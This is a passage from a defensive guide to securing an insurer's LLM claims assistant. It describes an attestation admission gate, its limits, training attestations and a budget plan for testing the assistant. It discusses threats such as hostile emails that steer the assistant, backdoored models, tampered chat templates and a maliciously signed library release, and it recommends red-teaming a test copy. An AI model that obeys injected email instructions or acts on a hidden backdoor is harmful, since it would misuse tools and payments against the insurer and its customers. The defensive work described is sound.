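| New attack technique | None, unless it targets files or records | Try the technique |
| A year without major changes | Repeat | Repeat |

A stolen key or a new attack technique can make an old result unreliable even if the system hasn't changed. An insurer that reassesses only when its own software changes would miss both, so somebody has to follow security announcements.

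A full test of a new model should include new attacks as well as the regression suite, which contains only attacks that worked on earlier versions.

### The gate in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*

An organisation can enforce some of these rules automatically. In March 2026, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos proposed an admission gate, a checkpoint that every artifact must pass before it enters training, fine-tuning or live use, in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. The supplier makes specific claims about the artifact, and the gate checks the evidence for each one. Signatures tie the claims to the artifact's hash, so an attacker can't attach a good model's records to a bad file.

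| What the supplier claims | Evidence for the gate |
|---|---|
| Which data, code, software and settings produced the artifact | A signed in-toto attestation with versions and hashes |
| Which artifact this is | Name, version and hash, with a signature if available |
| Whether it is safe to load | An approved file format and a declaration of any embedded code |
| What scanners found | Scan reports and the versions of the tools |
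| Which basic tests it passed | A summary of the tests and their hashes |
| Which permissions it needs | A policy covering network, file and processor access |

The gate first checks the format and enforces safe loading. It then verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans the packages and model files. An organisation can also connect tools that run a risky artifact in isolation and watch for unexpected programs or network connections. The gate allows the artifact, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine, and records the reason for each decision.

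Tan and colleagues describe a team that downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and shows the team what is missing, such as a signature or a copy in a safer format. If the model then shows suspicious activity when run in isolation, the gate blocks it.

The gate would help with some of the insurer's six faults. It could reject the 4-bit file if the conversion record named the wrong source weights, though a dishonest converter could sign a false record. It could also compare the permissions declared for the email tool with those the insurer has granted. The altered template might get through, because the proposed declaration of embedded code doesn't specifically mention chat templates. An attacker who controlled the gateway library's release pipeline could give a malicious release a valid signature, as happened with LiteLLM version 1.107.0 in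 October 2026, so the gate would depend on its scanners to catch it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks can't reliably detect a backdoor. The gate wouldn't check the hostile email.

Nobody has yet shown how well the gate works. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper that proposes an evaluation but reports no results. The evaluation would cover a compromised package, malicious files from Hugging Face and models with backdoors. It would measure the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule, the delay, and the workload of the people who examine quarantined artifacts.

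The share of attack steps blocked would be a poor measure on its own, since a gate that quarantined everything would get a perfect score. Tan and colleagues also plan to count false alarms on harmless artifacts, which may matter more in practice. Few publishers currently provide all the evidence a strict gate would require, so it could quarantine most of what a team wants to use, and staff would then probably start making exceptions.

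Better evidence about training may become available. *Training Witnesses* (2026) presents a system that attests to training runs and detects attacks on the data, with a practical amount of extra computation. Its trials covered models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. A gate could use such attestations to check claims about training, but they cover only that stage, so the insurer would still need to check the 4-bit conversion separately.

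### An order of work for a team with little money

Suppose the insurer has two engineers and almost no security budget. They should start with measures that limit several kinds of damage at once, and leave expensive investigations until last:

1. **Restrict the assistant.** Limit the email tool to the current claim, require approval for outside mail, and block network connections that the server doesn't need. These limits help even against faults that nobody finds.
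2. **List and pin the parts.** Record the hash of every file, along with the system prompt, the tool permissions and the people who can edit the manual.
3. **Check files before opening them.** Use safe formats, scan the downloads, compare the chat template with the original, and wait a few days before installing routine library updates.
4. **Make the 4-bit copy in-house.** Converting the signed weights is easier than proving that somebody else's copy is faithful, because the engineers don't have to reconstruct an unknown build environment.
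5. **Attack a test copy.** Write a few dozen hostile emails about realistic claims, send each one several times, and call the email tool directly. The test copy should have the same configuration as the live system. Save every successful attack for the regression suite.
6. **Question the contractor.** Ask which model wrote the synthetic letters and what instructions it received. If the answers are poor and the assistant can approve payments, pay for a white-box audit or retrain on better data.

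The engineers should also write down what they haven't checked. OWASP treats gaps in testing as findings, and a manager deciding whether the assistant may approve payments needs to know if nobody has looked for a backdoor.
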